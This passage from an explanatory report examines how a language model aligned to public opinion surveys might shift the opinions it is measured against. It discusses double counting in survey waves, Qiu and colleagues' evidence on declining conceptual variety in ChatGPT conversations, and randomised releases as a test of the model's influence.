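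The double counting would affect a survey even if moral questions have no correct answer for a group to miss. Each user in the mathematical model combines beliefs with the same variance rule as the developer who assumes no drift, and that rule treats a new wave as fresh evidence. If respondents partly repeat what the language model told them, the wave contains less new information than its size suggests, and the baseline's standard error will be too small.

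The speed of updating also matters. Suppose 50 per cent of the public favours some advice, the model gives it 70 per cent of the time, and each year the public moves a tenth of the way towards the model. If the developer then matches the model fully to the public, both settle at 52 per cent. If the developer closes only a fifth of the remaining gap each year, both settle at about 57 per cent, because the model has more time to influence the public. These rates are invented to illustrate how slow updates can let a model move public opinion further, even when opinion would otherwise have stayed still.

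The evidence that such a loop exists is weak. Qiu and colleagues used a small language model to simulate 100 people, and the group's views converged on an extreme on all four topics. Language models used as synthetic respondents already vary less than people, so we can infer little about a human public from this result.

Qiu and colleagues also measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages, using 837,989 conversations from a website that gave free access to ChatGPT. Over time, variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. The trend turned downwards when the website switched to a newer version of either model, which fits the hypothesis. When they followed the most active users individually, all six measures of variety pointed to a decline, but only two of the results were statistically significant. They call the evidence preliminary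 and say they do not know what caused the drops. People may have begun using the newer versions for a narrower range of tasks, which would reduce the variety of concepts without changing anyone's values.

### Detecting the model's influence

Comparing the model's users with non-users is a flawed test because the two groups differ to begin with. In Anthropic Public Record, people who used AI every day both at work and in private were less worried than the general public about every harm listed. Anthropic thinks this probably reflects the outlook of early adopters. Nearly two thirds of these heavy users said they were quick to adopt new technology, compared with 30 per cent of the public.

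Comparing how much users and non-users change is better than comparing their levels of support. Suppose support for the daughter's return rises from 50 to 57 per cent among users and from 55 to 57 per cent among non-users. Users have moved 5 points further towards the model's position. If the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, the model's influence explains the difference. However, with 1,000 separate respondents in each group and wave, the margin of error on that difference is 6.2 points, so a survey of that size could not confirm the effect. Non-users also read AI-written text and talk to users, which would make the influence look smaller than it is.

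A randomised release would give stronger evidence. After changing how the model handles family duty, the developer could give the new version to a random half of consenting users and leave the others on the old one for six months. Both groups would then answer the survey, which would include questions about family duty and about values the update did not touch. If the groups differed only in their answers about family duty, the update would be the likely cause. Qiu and colleagues note that AI companies are well placed to run such trials, and suggest that outside researchers could use a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies for randomly chosen volunteers.

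If a trial finds that the model has changed people's opinions, the developer still has to decide whether to count the change. Some users may have changed their minds because the model gave them a good argument, as a book or a friend might have. Others may only have picked up the model's habits. Until the developer knows which, it could leave the affected value at its earlier baseline, publish the size of the effect, and ask respondents in the next wave whether they want the model to follow opinions it helped form.
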